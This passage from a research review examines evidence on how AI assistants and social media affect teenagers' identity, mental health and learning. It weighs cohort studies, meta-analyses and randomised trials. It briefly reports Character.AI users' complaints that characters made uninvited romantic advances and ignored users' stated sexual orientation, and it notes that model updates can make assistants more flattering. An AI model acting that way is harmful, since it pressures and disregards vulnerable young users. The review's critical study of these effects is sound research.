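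### The case that assistants widen exploration

Teenagers have long tried out identities in places where mistakes have few consequences. They copy characters from novels, fill diaries with people they might become and join online groups under invented names. A chatbot can be another such place, and for some teenagers it may be the best one available. A gay boy in a small town may know nobody he dares to tell. Talking to a chatbot doesn't replace a frank conversation with a friend, because he wasn't going to have one. It may help him find words for what he feels and practise saying them. Ha and her co-authors accept much of this, saying that AI can benefit teenagers who are rural, disabled or LGBTQIA+, or who have little access to counselling.

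The best description of such use comes from Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026), in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*. They analysed posts by 4,172 people on the official Discord server of Character.AI, a service where users chat with invented characters. Half were aged 13 to 17, and 59% had made characters themselves. They rotated through casts of characters as their moods and favourite shows changed, and few resembled a lonely child with a single artificial friend. Some turned their chats into fan fiction. One 17-year-old relived middle school in a role-play. Others built clones of themselves, an annoying younger sister, a trio of fake friends who left them out, or a "closeted transgender therapist". Blake and colleagues interpret part of this as rehearsing new identities and working through hard experiences.

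In Marcia's terms, that looks like a lot of exploration. But people who post on a fan server are unusually keen, and the study didn't measure whether anyone's identity became clearer. The posts also show the model narrowing users' options. Users complained that characters made uninvited romantic advances, ignored a user's stated sexual orientation and assumed that everyone was "she". The company announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chats with characters from 25 November 2025.

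RESIC's *New article publication* (2026), a summary of a study by Maheux and two colleagues, reports that young adults who used generative AI for learning and exploration had less depression, anxiety and loneliness. This is an association, and people who feel well may be more inclined to explore. Nagata and colleagues add that chatbots may be replacing worse habits, such as scrolling through distressing news for hours.

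A diary doesn't answer, a novel is the same for every reader, and people in an online group argue back. An assistant, by contrast, replies to the girl at once, responds to her in particular, and is usually approving. That makes it more useful for trying out an identity, and probably also a stronger influence on which one she keeps. I expect the effect to depend heavily on whether it offers her alternatives or tells her who she is.

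### What would show that AI caused foreclosure

To test whether AI assistants cause foreclosure, which is commitment without much exploration, researchers would have to measure exploration and commitment separately in the same teenagers, starting before heavy use and continuing for years. Commitments would have to form or persist with less exploration than in similar teenagers who used AI less or differently. The change should also appear in the areas of life that a teenager discussed with the assistant. For example, a boy who let it choose his career but never mentioned religion should look foreclosed only about work.

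Even that could mislead, because a teenager who hates uncertainty may both commit to an identity early and like quick answers. A person's state of mind can affect how they use AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a large longitudinal study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI. Random assignment would solve this without taking assistants away from anyone. Half the participants could get an assistant that answers questions about who they are, and the other half one that first asks what else they have considered.

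The trial would have to be large. If 15% of teenagers would end up foreclosed with the questioning version and 20% with the answering one, researchers would need about 900 in each group, before allowing for dropouts, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

No published study appears to have tracked AI use and identity status together over time. The closest evidence is a survey of 152 pupils at three Shanghai schools, which Qiu and colleagues ran alongside their interviews. The correlation between ego identity (how settled a pupil's sense of self was) and trust in chatbots was 0.13, which was not statistically significant. With so few pupils, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.28. The survey measured trust rather than use, and only once.

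Qiu and colleagues' study couldn't have detected foreclosure anyway, because its 12-item questionnaire gives a single score, which doesn't separate a pupil who explored before committing from one who never explored. They had first tried a 64-item questionnaire that distinguishes all four statuses, but pupils found the full survey overwhelming and struggled with items on religion and dating. Ha's team is now recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for an 18-month study using data from their phones. That study could test relational displacement, but its announced outcomes are relationships, mental health and school achievement, not identity status.

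## What long-term studies of social media found

For more than ten years, researchers have followed teenagers who use social media, much longer than anyone has followed users of AI assistants. Social media apps mostly show teenagers what other people have posted, while assistants answer them. But teenagers use both nearly every day, and many parents fear that both change children gradually. Studies of social media are therefore the closest thing to a test of whether using a digital product a little each day causes harm over time. They also contain mistakes that researchers could repeat when studying AI.

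### The pooled results

*Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development* (Teague, Somoray and colleagues, 2026) combined 153 longitudinal studies, which measure the same children at least twice. The studies drew on 115 separate cohorts, and the children were about 13 on average. Social media use was mostly linked to worse outcomes, and most of the links were small. Each figure below is a correlation (r) between how much children used social media and how they were doing later, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one.

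| Outcome | r | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Problematic internet use | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Substance use | 0.14 | 0.08 to 0.19 |
| Internalising problems, such as anxiety and withdrawal | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.25 |
| Externalising problems, such as aggression | 0.13 | 0.07 to 0.19 |
| Depression | 0.09 | 0.06 to 0.12 |
| School achievement | −0.07 | −0.11 to −0.02 |
| Self-perception | −0.14 | −0.26 to −0.01 |

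Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other. For depression, that is 0.09², or about 0.8%. If both measures follow a bell curve and teenagers are split into a heavier-using half and a lighter-using half, about 53% of the heavier users would have more depressive symptoms than the typical teenager, compared with 47% of the lighter users. This difference is too small for a parent to tell from a teenager's screen time whether the teenager is depressed.

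Even this small link may not be an effect of social media. Only about a fifth of the effect sizes were adjusted for how the child was doing at the start. Without that adjustment, a boy who spends his evenings on Instagram because he is already depressed counts as a case of heavy use followed by depression.

When Teague and colleagues kept only the studies they rated good, social media use still predicted depression, substance use and lower self-perception, but its link with school achievement was no longer statistically significant. Results for most outcomes varied between studies far more than chance would explain, so the links are probably much stronger for some children or platforms than for others. The pattern also differed by type of screen use, as children who played more video games did slightly better on attention and planning later on (r = 0.10), though they were also more aggressive.

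### Does the harm build up?

Teague and colleagues grouped the studies by the time between measuring social media use and measuring the outcome. The link between use and depression was weaker over longer gaps, but the link with substance use was not. If social media did its damage slowly, the link should grow stronger as years of use add up.

| Time between the two measurements | Depression | Substance use |
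|---|---|---|
| Up to a year | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| One to three years | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| More than three years | 0.03 | 0.18 |

A simple model helps to interpret this. Say that a year of heavy use adds b points to a teenager's depressive symptoms, and that a fraction a of any increase is still there a year later. After n years of heavy use, she is worse off by

total = b × (1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹)

Suppose each year of social media use makes a person worse off by b = 1 point. If a third of the harm carries over from each year to the next, the total never passes 1.5 points, however long she keeps using it. If 90% carries over, the total reaches 4.1 points after five years and eventually approaches 10. A study that followed her for only one year would find the same 1 point in both cases.

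The depression figures look more like the case where a third of the harm carries over. In that case, a year's heavy use does some harm, but most of it fades, and a teenager who cuts down recovers. The substance-use figures look more like lasting harm, which would make sense if teenagers who start vaping find it hard to stop. But a taste for risk could also lead the same teenagers to spend more time online and to drink. The link would then last even if social media didn't cause the substance use.

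The fading link is only weak evidence that harm doesn't accumulate. A girl's use at 13 is a poor guide to her use at 16, and this alone would weaken the long-term correlation, even if harm built up in girls who kept up their use. The short and long follow-ups also came from different studies, and Teague and colleagues urge caution because there were few of them. Their statistical test seems to check whether the three figures are all zero, rather than whether they differ from one another.

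### The Melbourne cohort

Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, took more trouble than most to rule out other explanations. They used annual surveys of 1,195 young people in Melbourne, whom researchers had recruited from 43 schools in 2012 at about the age of nine. They wanted to know how social media use at any age from 12 to 18 affected mental health a year later, and worked it out in four steps:

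1. They lined up three surveys in a row. A girl's social media use at 14, for example, went with her circumstances at 13 and her mental health at 15.
2. They fitted a model that predicted her chance of high depressive symptoms at 15 from her use at 14 and from other things that might affect both. These included her sex and neighbourhood, and the previous year's depressive symptoms, anxiety, bullying by peers, support from parents, sleep, exercise and social media use.
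3. They used the model to predict every participant's risk as if that person used social media for less than an hour a day, leaving everything else unchanged. They repeated this for one to two hours and for more than two.
4. They averaged the predictions at each level of use and subtracted one average from another.

Statisticians call this g-computation. The same people represent both the heavy and the light users, so the two groups cannot differ in sleep or earlier depression. The method still depends on the model being right, and it can't adjust for anything the surveys didn't measure, such as a parent's illness.

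Teenagers who used social media for more than two hours a day had 6.3 more cases of high depressive symptoms per 100 a year later than those who used it for less than one hour (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 9.9). Their risk was 1.29 times as high, which implies roughly 28 cases per 100 heavy users and 22 per 100 light users. Most of this gap was between heavy users and those who used social media for one to two hours, who had 5.6 fewer cases per 100 than heavy users. Poor well-being was also more common among heavy users, by 4.9 cases per 100, but the overall results for anxiety and self-harm were inconclusive.

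Six extra cases in every 100 and 0.8% of the variation are effects of about the same size, although the first sounds far worse. With equal numbers of heavy and light users, rates of 28% and 22% would correspond to a correlation of about 0.07.

The estimates were largest at ages 12 and 13, with 10.8 extra cases of high depressive symptoms per 100 girls and 7.2 per 100 boys. Where an effect remained in the later teens, it was about half as big. This fits Anne Maheux's belief that 10- to 14-year-olds are the most vulnerable, but the intervals are wide (2.7 to 18.9 for the girls), and several earlier cohort studies found no difference by age. Few 12-year-olds in the cohort spent more than two hours a day on social media, whereas about half the girls did by 17 or 18. Heavy users at 12 may therefore have been unusual in ways the surveys didn't capture, such as having parents who set few rules,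 and this could explain the larger estimates rather than greater vulnerability at that age.

The figure of 6.3 is the estimated effect of one year's use on the next year's symptoms. It does not measure the effect of six years of heavy use, because the model holds the previous year's use constant and so leaves out harm that earlier use had already done. Estimating the effect of six years would mean comparing whole histories, such as heavy use from age 12 to 18 with light use over the same years. This is difficult because poor sleep at 14, for example, may be both a result of social media use at 13 and a cause of more use at 15. If researchers adjust for sleep in the ordinary way, they remove part of the harm they want to measure, and if they ignore it, they leave in a confounder.

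About 79% of participants were missing at least one answer that the analysis needed, so the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates. They also could not separate teenagers who used no social media from those who used it for up to an hour, so their results provide little evidence about what a complete ban would do.

### The dispute over screen time

Psychologists disagree more about what these correlations imply than about how large they are. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) make the sceptics' case in *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*. Most of them work at the Oxford Internet Institute, and they include Andrew Przybylski, a prominent critic of the evidence for harm. They examined 25 influential reviews and found that most of the underlying studies collected all their data at one point in time and that results varied widely. They add that links with mental health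 shrink when researchers control for how teenagers were doing at the start.

Mansfield and colleagues object mainly to the use of screen time as a measure. Teenagers are bad at estimating their own hours, and even a perfect count would treat an hour of messaging a cousin the same as an hour of looking at thinner girls. Screen time can also be a proxy for something else, such as lost sleep. The researchers further object to "mono-causal technological determinism", which means concluding that smartphones caused teenage depression to rise because it rose as they spread. Other things, such as inequality and the pandemic, affected teenagers over the same years. They cite a 2024 report by the US National Academies, which concluded that the published literature does not support the claim that social media changes adolescent health at the population level.

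Jonathan Haidt, the best-known advocate of the opposite view, argued in his book *The Anxious Generation* that a childhood spent on phones has damaged young people's mental health. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) answer many of the sceptics' points, though not Mansfield's paper directly. They distinguish between whether social media is safe for a child now and whether it caused the rise in teenage depression in the 2010s, and they argue that doubt about the second is no reason to leave children with an unsafe product.

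Haidt and Rausch also think sceptics get small numbers by averaging together results that should be kept separate. A meta-analysis by Jeff Hancock and colleagues found almost no link between social media use and an overall measure of well-being (r = 0.01), but the link with depression alone was about 0.13. Averages can also hide differences between heavy and light users. Among 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet criteria for depression as those who spent less than one. But that comparison comes from a single survey, so depression may have led to the heavy use.

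#### A small shift can move many people

A calculation by Haidt and Rausch shows why a small average effect can still matter. On a common well-being scale, scores average about 51 with a standard deviation of 7, and a score below 41 suggests probable depression. If scores follow a bell curve, 7.7% of people fall below 41. In experiments, cutting back on social media raised well-being by about 0.22 standard deviations, or 1.5 points. If everyone's score rose by that much, only 5.0% would fall below 41. The number of people with probable depression would drop by about a third, although hardly anyone would notice a 1.5-point change in themselves.

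The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on people near the bottom of the scale gaining as much as everyone else. The true fall would be smaller if depressed people benefit less, perhaps because their only friends are online, and larger if heavy use contributed to their depression.

#### Which came first

Candice Odgers, a developmental psychologist, has argued that studies which follow people over time show unhappy teenagers turning to social media, rather than social media making them unhappy. After Babel's *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression at a Later Time?* (2025), an article on Haidt's site, examines the three studies she relied on. One, of Finnish adolescents, measured activities such as chatting and sharing pictures rather than time spent. In the second, Hancock's meta-analysis, the studies over time showed no link in either direction. In the third, a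 study of 597 Canadian schoolchildren, depression predicted later social media use among girls. Among boys, social media use predicted later depression about as strongly, but the result just missed statistical significance.

The article then cites three studies in support of Haidt. By the article's description, only one tested both whether social media use predicts later depressive symptoms and whether symptoms predict later use, but the article presents all three as agreeing that social media use comes first. That study used data on US children aged 9 to 13 and compared each child with their own average. When a child's social media use rose, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later (standardised effects of 0.07 and 0.09), while a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. This is good evidence for Haidt's view, although another event, such as losing friends, could still explain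 both the extra use and the symptoms.

The two sides also disagree about the risks of being wrong. Haidt and Rausch ask readers to decide which view is more likely right, the standard used in civil trials. They argue that unnecessary restrictions would only make children wait a few years to use social media, while wrongly trusting it could damage the mental health of millions of them. Mansfield and colleagues think restrictions can also do harm, for example to gay and transgender teenagers who find support online. They add that South Korea barred under-16s from online games at night for ten years with no apparent effect.

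Both sides have something at stake. Haidt has a book and a campaign to defend. Two of Mansfield's co-authors, including Przybylski, have contributed to a research project involving Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, though they declare that nobody promised them anything in return.

The better cohort studies of social media keep finding a small effect. Sceptics are right that hours of use are a poor measure and that most early studies could not show cause, but weak measures usually hide effects rather than create them. Only experiments can show whether social media causes the effect.

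### What happens when people start or stop

Between 2004 and 2006, Facebook opened to US colleges in stages, which created a natural experiment. In a natural experiment, events sort people into groups much as a researcher might have done. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes over the same period at colleges that were still waiting:

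effect = (after − before, with Facebook) − (after − before, without Facebook)

Suppose the share of students with depression rises from 25% to 29% at colleges that get Facebook, and from 20% to 22% at colleges that don't have it yet. The estimated effect of Facebook is 4 − 2 = 2 percentage points. The two groups of colleges can start with different rates of depression, but the estimate is valid only if those rates would have changed by the same amount without Facebook.

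The data showed that students' mental health got worse after Facebook arrived, and more of them said that poor mental health was hurting their academic work. *Using social media may be hazardous to your mental health* (Todesco, 2022) reports increases of 9% for depression and 12% for generalised anxiety disorder. Braghieri and colleagues think students were comparing themselves unfavourably with others. Their method also captures effects on students who never joined but whose friends did, which cohort studies usually miss. But these students were young adults, and the Facebook of 2004 was a website they mostly visited on a computer, so the findings may be a poor guide to how TikTok affects a 12-year-old.

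Other economists have compared places that got fast internet earlier with places that got it later. Haidt and Rausch list studies from Germany, Italy, Spain and the US in which mental health worsened as fast internet spread, most of all among young women. These studies rest on the assumption that fast internet increased social media use, but fast internet also brought games, pornography and online shopping. Haidt and Rausch also found one US study with the opposite result. The explanation given in that study is a stronger local economy.

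#### Paying people to stop

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a random group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. These users spent more time with friends and family, knew less about the news and felt slightly better, by about 0.09 standard deviations. The improvement in how people felt was smaller in a trial of some 35,000 people before the 2020 election. People who left Facebook for six weeks felt 0.06 standard deviations better than people who left for one week, and the difference for Instagram was 0.04.

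Meta ran its own trial in 2020, which became public through a lawsuit in 2025. According to the company's summary, people who gave up Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta stopped the work and dismissed the findings as "tainted" by media coverage of the company. It had an obvious motive to dismiss them, but the objection has some merit. People always know when they have given up Facebook, and those who have read that it makes people miserable may expect to feel better without it.

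Haidt and Rausch rely most on a meta-analysis of 32 trials with 5,544 participants, in which cutting back on social media reduced depression by 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist who doubts the harms, pooled 27 trials and found an average benefit of 0.09, which was not statistically significant. Other researchers then split Ferguson's trials by length. People who stopped for less than a week felt worse (−0.18), while those who stopped for longer felt better (0.16). People seem to miss social media at first and benefit only later, so a short trial can show the opposite effect from a longer one.

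The biggest trials found effects of around 0.05, while the smaller ones, when pooled, found around 0.2. Small trials tend to overstate the effect because researchers and journals are less likely to publish those that find nothing. The biggest trials each removed only one app, so people could move to another, which may have reduced the measured effect. For adults who cut back on all their social media, the true average is probably between the two. Few of the participants in any of these trials were under 18.

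Trials like these also can't show what would happen if everyone stopped together. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked US college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for a month. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. If most other students on campus were giving up the app too, the average fell below zero, meaning that students would, on average, pay for everyone to quit together. A girl who quits Snapchat while her friends stay on it loses her group chats, so a trial that removes only her measures the loneliness of leaving along with any benefit.

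#### Habit and self-control

An app that makes people slightly unhappy could still keep them for years if using it makes them want to use it more. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, built this into an economic model and tested it on about 2,000 American adults. In the model, a person carries a stock of habit from one period to the next:

habit next period = ρ × (habit now + use now)

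The number ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly a habit fades. With ρ at 0.5, someone who starts with no habit and uses an app for 60 minutes a day builds up a habit of 30 after one period, 45 after two and eventually nearly 60. The larger the habit, the more she enjoys each further minute. The model also includes temptation. When she plans her week, she chooses how much use suits her best, but with the phone in her hand she gives extra weight to using it now.

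Allcott, Gentzkow and Song paid some participants to cut their social media use for three weeks. These participants kept using their phones less after the payments ended, as the habit equation predicts. Other participants got an app that let them set their own daily limits. Someone with perfect self-control would not need a limit, but many participants set them and used social media less as a result. Using these results in the model, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

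That figure measures time that people would rather have spent otherwise, not depression or lost skills. The participants were adults, and teenagers might well have more trouble resisting temptation. But such a habit is itself a slow effect, because each session makes the next a little more likely without doing anything noticeable on its own. The participants also gave little thought to how today's use would affect tomorrow's. People who didn't notice a habit forming would be unlikely to report it in a survey.

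### Trials with schoolchildren

Because nearly all these experiments studied adults, the British government commissioned pilots with teenagers. Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) describes interviews with 309 young people aged 13 to 17 and their parents, before and after a month of restrictions in May. One group limited each app to 15 minutes a day, another stopped using social media from 9pm to 7am, a third deleted the apps, and a control group changed nothing.

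Many of the teenagers said they slept better, concentrated more and spent more time with their families. The night curfew was the easiest restriction to enforce and the one families were most likely to keep. Teenagers who deleted their apps reported the biggest gains in focus but also the most trouble keeping up with friends. In every group, the teenagers were frustrated at first but calmer after about a week, much as in the trials with adults.

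The pilots can't show that the restrictions caused any of this. Savanta assigned teenagers to groups partly based on their preferences, and some switched to a restriction they found easier. Nobody checked what they did on their phones, and the month included a school holiday with good weather. The pilots are more useful for showing how restrictions fail. Teenagers moved to laptops and old phones, or scrolled more before the 9pm cut-off.

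The IRL Trial ("in real life"), under way in Bradford in northern England, is a controlled trial of limits on pupils' social media use. Amy Orben, a Cambridge psychologist, runs it with Dan Lewer of Born in Bradford, a long-running health study. University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study* describes a plan to include about 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15 at ten schools. For six weeks, an app limits half the year groups to an hour of social media a day and blocks it from 9pm to 7am. The other half have the same app without the limits. The trial's public register entry, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), lists anxiety as the main outcome.

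The researchers assign whole year groups by chance, so most of a pupil's classmates face the same limits as she does. This deals with much of the loneliness problem, but it has a cost. Pupils in the same year share teachers and friends, so 4,000 of them provide less information than 4,000 strangers would:

effective sample = pupils / (1 + (pupils per group − 1) × ICC)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in anxiety that lies between year groups rather than within them. If the ICC is 0.01, which is a guess, 30 groups of about 133 pupils would give an effective sample of about 1,700 and an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.14 standard deviations. The trial should therefore detect an effect on anxiety as large as the 0.28 that Haidt and Rausch cite, but would probably miss one as small as those in the largest deactivation trials.

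The trial had published no results by early December 2026. Born in Bradford expected to finish collecting data before Christmas, and the Cambridge team aims to complete the analysis by mid-summer 2027. The trial tests only six weeks of reduced social media use. If anxiety falls, heavy use was probably keeping it up. If nothing changes, the harm may not exist, or it may take longer than six weeks to undo.

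Britain plans to ban under-16s from social media by spring 2027, after Australia set the same minimum age, and this will allow a much larger test. *UK Study to Examine Social Media Ban's Impact on Teens* (Manga, 2026) reports that more than 300,000 young people will take part in research on the ban's effects on mental health. One project, described by Wellcome, builds on an existing study of more than 3,000 children aged 11 to 14, so it has records from before the ban. Researchers will be able to see what happens when nearly all of a child's friends leave social media together. But because the ban will apply to every child in the country at the same time, there will be no unaffected group of the same age to compare them with.

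### Mistakes that AI research could avoid

Teague and colleagues found too few studies of AI chatbots to pool their results across outcomes. A review for the UK government found no existing reviews of how time spent on AI chat apps affects adolescents' mental health. Researchers in this field have therefore barely formed habits, and Mansfield and colleagues wrote their paper largely to keep them from copying the way social media has been studied.

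Mansfield and colleagues think that counting hours of AI use would be even worse than counting hours of social media use. A user might spend an hour on algebra hints, on a story about dragons or on asking repeatedly whether a friend is angry. Researchers could tell these uses apart because the service keeps a record of every conversation. Privacy laws in some places, such as Britain and California, entitle users to a copy of their own data. Mansfield and colleagues suggest asking users to donate it, which would give researchers better data than they have usually had on social media.

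Combining outcomes into one score would be just as unhelpful. If an assistant makes a boy less lonely but a worse writer, a general measure of how he is doing might show little or no change, like the 0.01 in Hancock's meta-analysis. Combining users' results can hide opposite effects in the same way.

Trials that take assistants away for a few days could mislead, as the shortest social media trials did. A pupil who loses her assistant will probably do worse on the next day's homework and feel annoyed. She might be dependent on it, or she might simply miss a useful tool, and only a longer trial could show whether she recovers. If her classmates all hand in essays polished by AI, she may also get lower marks for the same work as before, which is a reason to assign whole classes or year groups, as in Bradford.

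The product will also change during any long study. The Melbourne surveys covered social media use from 2014 to 2021, while the platforms changed a great deal, and the researchers could only ask about total time. Assistants change faster, sometimes within months, and an update can make one more flattering or more willing to give full answers. Unless researchers record which model each person used and when, they will average results across very different products that share a name.

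Starting without a baseline is the hardest mistake to correct later. Most of the effect sizes that Teague and colleagues collected did not account for how children were doing at the start, and no one can go back and measure that. In the US, 36% of nine-year-olds have already used an AI chatbot or companion, so researchers who want to measure children's writing, friendships and mood before first use would have to start with children aged eight or younger.

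## Students and beginners who practised with AI

If the research on practice is right, an assistant will hold a student back when it does work she could have managed with effort, and the loss will show only when she has to work alone. To test this, researchers give an assistant to a randomly chosen group, then take it away and compare that group with the others on an unaided test.

### When the assistant goes away

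Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three trials of this kind with 1,222 adults in the US. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, and about half of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. It already had each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the answer. The researchers then removed it without warning for the last three problems. There was no penalty for wrong answers, and anyone could skip a problem by clicking a button. People who had lost the assistant solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% in the control group.

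The study's exclusion rule probably inflated this gap. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who couldn't do basic fractions, but people with the assistant could pass that test by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 with the assistant. If both groups started with the same share of weak participants, about 44 people stayed in the assistant group who would otherwise have been removed. If those 44 solved one in ten of the final problems, the rest of their group would have averaged about 72%, and removing them would close almost all of the gap.

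Liu and colleagues acknowledged the problem and fixed it in their second trial, with 667 people. Everyone first tried three easy problems alone, and the researchers used only those to decide whom to exclude. They removed about 12% of each group. They also gave the control group a sidebar with solutions they had already seen, and removed it when the other group lost the assistant. After 11 problems with the assistant, people solved 71% of the final three, compared with 77% in the control group (d = 0.20). They skipped 10%, compared with 7% in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance.

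The third trial used reading practice questions for the SAT, a US college entrance exam. After five questions with the assistant, people got 76% of the next three right, compared with 89% in the control group (d = 0.42). They skipped 8% of those questions, compared with 1% in the control group. Liu and colleagues counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the passage in that time. The final sample was only 168 people.

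A small drop in unaided scores therefore looks real, while the evidence that people give up sooner is mixed. The cause of the drop is also unclear. The control group in the second trial had just done 11 fraction problems and seen the correct solution after every mistake, which is a useful warm-up for adults who last added fractions at school. The assistant group may have missed that warm-up, in which case another ten minutes of practice could close the gap. Participants also received the same payment regardless of their scores, so those who had just watched GPT-5 solve 11 problems in seconds had little reason to work hard on the next one themselves.

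#### Learning something new

Adults who once learned fractions have already acquired the skill, even if they are out of practice. To test whether an assistant stops people from gaining a skill, researchers need one the participants have never learned. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a little-known library of ready-made code for writing Python programs that do several things at once. None of the developers had used Trio before. All of them could search the web, and half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution on request.

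The developers who had used the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz taken straight afterwards without AI, while the others averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The effect size was 0.74, but with 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, which was not statistically significant.

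The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The typical developer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, compared with one for the typical developer with AI. Shen and Tamkin think much of the learning came from these errors, especially those caused by misunderstanding Trio rather than by typing mistakes. If so, the errors were a desirable difficulty that the assistant removed.

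This is the clearest experimental case of failure to acquire a skill. The developers with AI did not get worse at anything. They finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people in the other group did not. An employer judging only the finished code would have preferred the developers with AI.

Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping their control group away from AI. In their first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work alone used an assistant anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter instructions. The researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked participants' screen recordings. Online trials without such checks may underestimate the effect of AI if some of the control group used it too.

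### Asking for answers and asking for hints

After the second fraction trial, Liu and colleagues asked people how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the control group.

Asking for answers may not have caused the worse results, because people chose for themselves how to use the assistant. The 37 who ignored it worked alone, as the control group did, yet they solved 89% of the final problems against the control group's 77%. Ignoring the assistant can't have taught them fractions, so they were presumably better at fractions, or more willing to try, from the start. Likewise, those who asked for answers may have been weaker or less interested. All the groups did about equally well on the first three problems, but those were so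 easy that they would hardly separate people who are comfortable with fractions from those who just get by.

Shen and Tamkin's screen recordings have the same limitation, though they show in much more detail what people did. The researchers sorted 24 of the developers with AI into six patterns of use:

| Pattern | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
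| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The first three patterns roughly preserved learning, with scores close to or above the 67% scored by developers who had no AI. The 86% score comes from two people, so it is very weak evidence. It is more useful to compare the seven who asked only about concepts with the four who had AI fix their errors. Both groups asked for plenty of help, but the seven worked through their own mistakes and finished nine minutes sooner. Still, developers who understood Trio quickly may have needed to ask only about concepts, and those who were lost may have kept pasting in errors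 for that reason. Anthropic says that the analysis draws no causal link between the patterns and learning.

#### A school trial that assigned the kind of help

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) tested whether hints are better than answers by controlling which students got which. The study involved nearly a thousand students aged roughly 14 to 17 at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

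During practice, some classes had only their textbooks and notes, and others had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4. A third set had a tutor version of GPT-4 instructed to give hints and never the full solution. The scores below are out of 100 and adjusted for earlier grades and other differences.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Unaided exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
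| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor that gave hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students with the plain chatbot did much better during practice but worse than every other group in the exam. The tutor version prevented this loss. Students who used it scored more than twice as much as the textbook group during practice, but learned no more. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have overestimated how much the tutor helped students learn.

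The usual summary of this result is that the chatbot lowered exam scores by 17%. The loss in Turkey was 5.4 points out of 100, or 0.19 standard deviations, which is 17% of the control group's score. The first fraction trial and the Trio quiz each found a gap of about 17 percentage points, which is a different measure.

Bastani and colleagues think that students used the plain chatbot as a "crutch", and the effects of the chatbot's mistakes support this. The most common message from students was "What is the answer?", and in tests GPT-4 answered that correctly only 51% of the time. If students had been studying its solutions, a faulty method on a practice problem should have made them do worse on the matching exam problem, but the researchers found no sign of this. Arithmetic errors, which students could have spotted fairly easily, also lowered practice scores about as much as logical errors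 did, so many students apparently copied whatever the chatbot wrote.

The trial doesn't isolate the effect of hints, because the tutor version also had correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, which made it more accurate. The copying suggests that limiting answers mattered more than improving accuracy. Today's models rarely get school maths wrong, so a student who copies now would get better homework marks than these students did and have even less reason to check.

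The students misjudged how the AI had affected their learning. Those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they would have without it. Students who reread a passage instead of testing themselves similarly overestimate how much they have learned.

### Trials in which AI raised unaided scores

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got the opposite result with an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College, in the US, 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write a short essay on it. Half could use ChatGPT or any other AI, and about two thirds of those did. Being allowed to use AI raised the average score on a test taken without it straight afterwards by 6.7 percentage points, from 56% (0.27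 standard deviations). A week later, the students who had been allowed AI were still 5.1 points ahead, and the essays they then wrote unaided were clearer and more relevant to the question.

Some students broke the rules on the first test, more of them in the AI group. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains only a modest part of the gain.

They have a simple model of why AI might help here. A student learns both by researching a subject and by writing about it:

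knowledge = θᵣ × research + θ_w × writing

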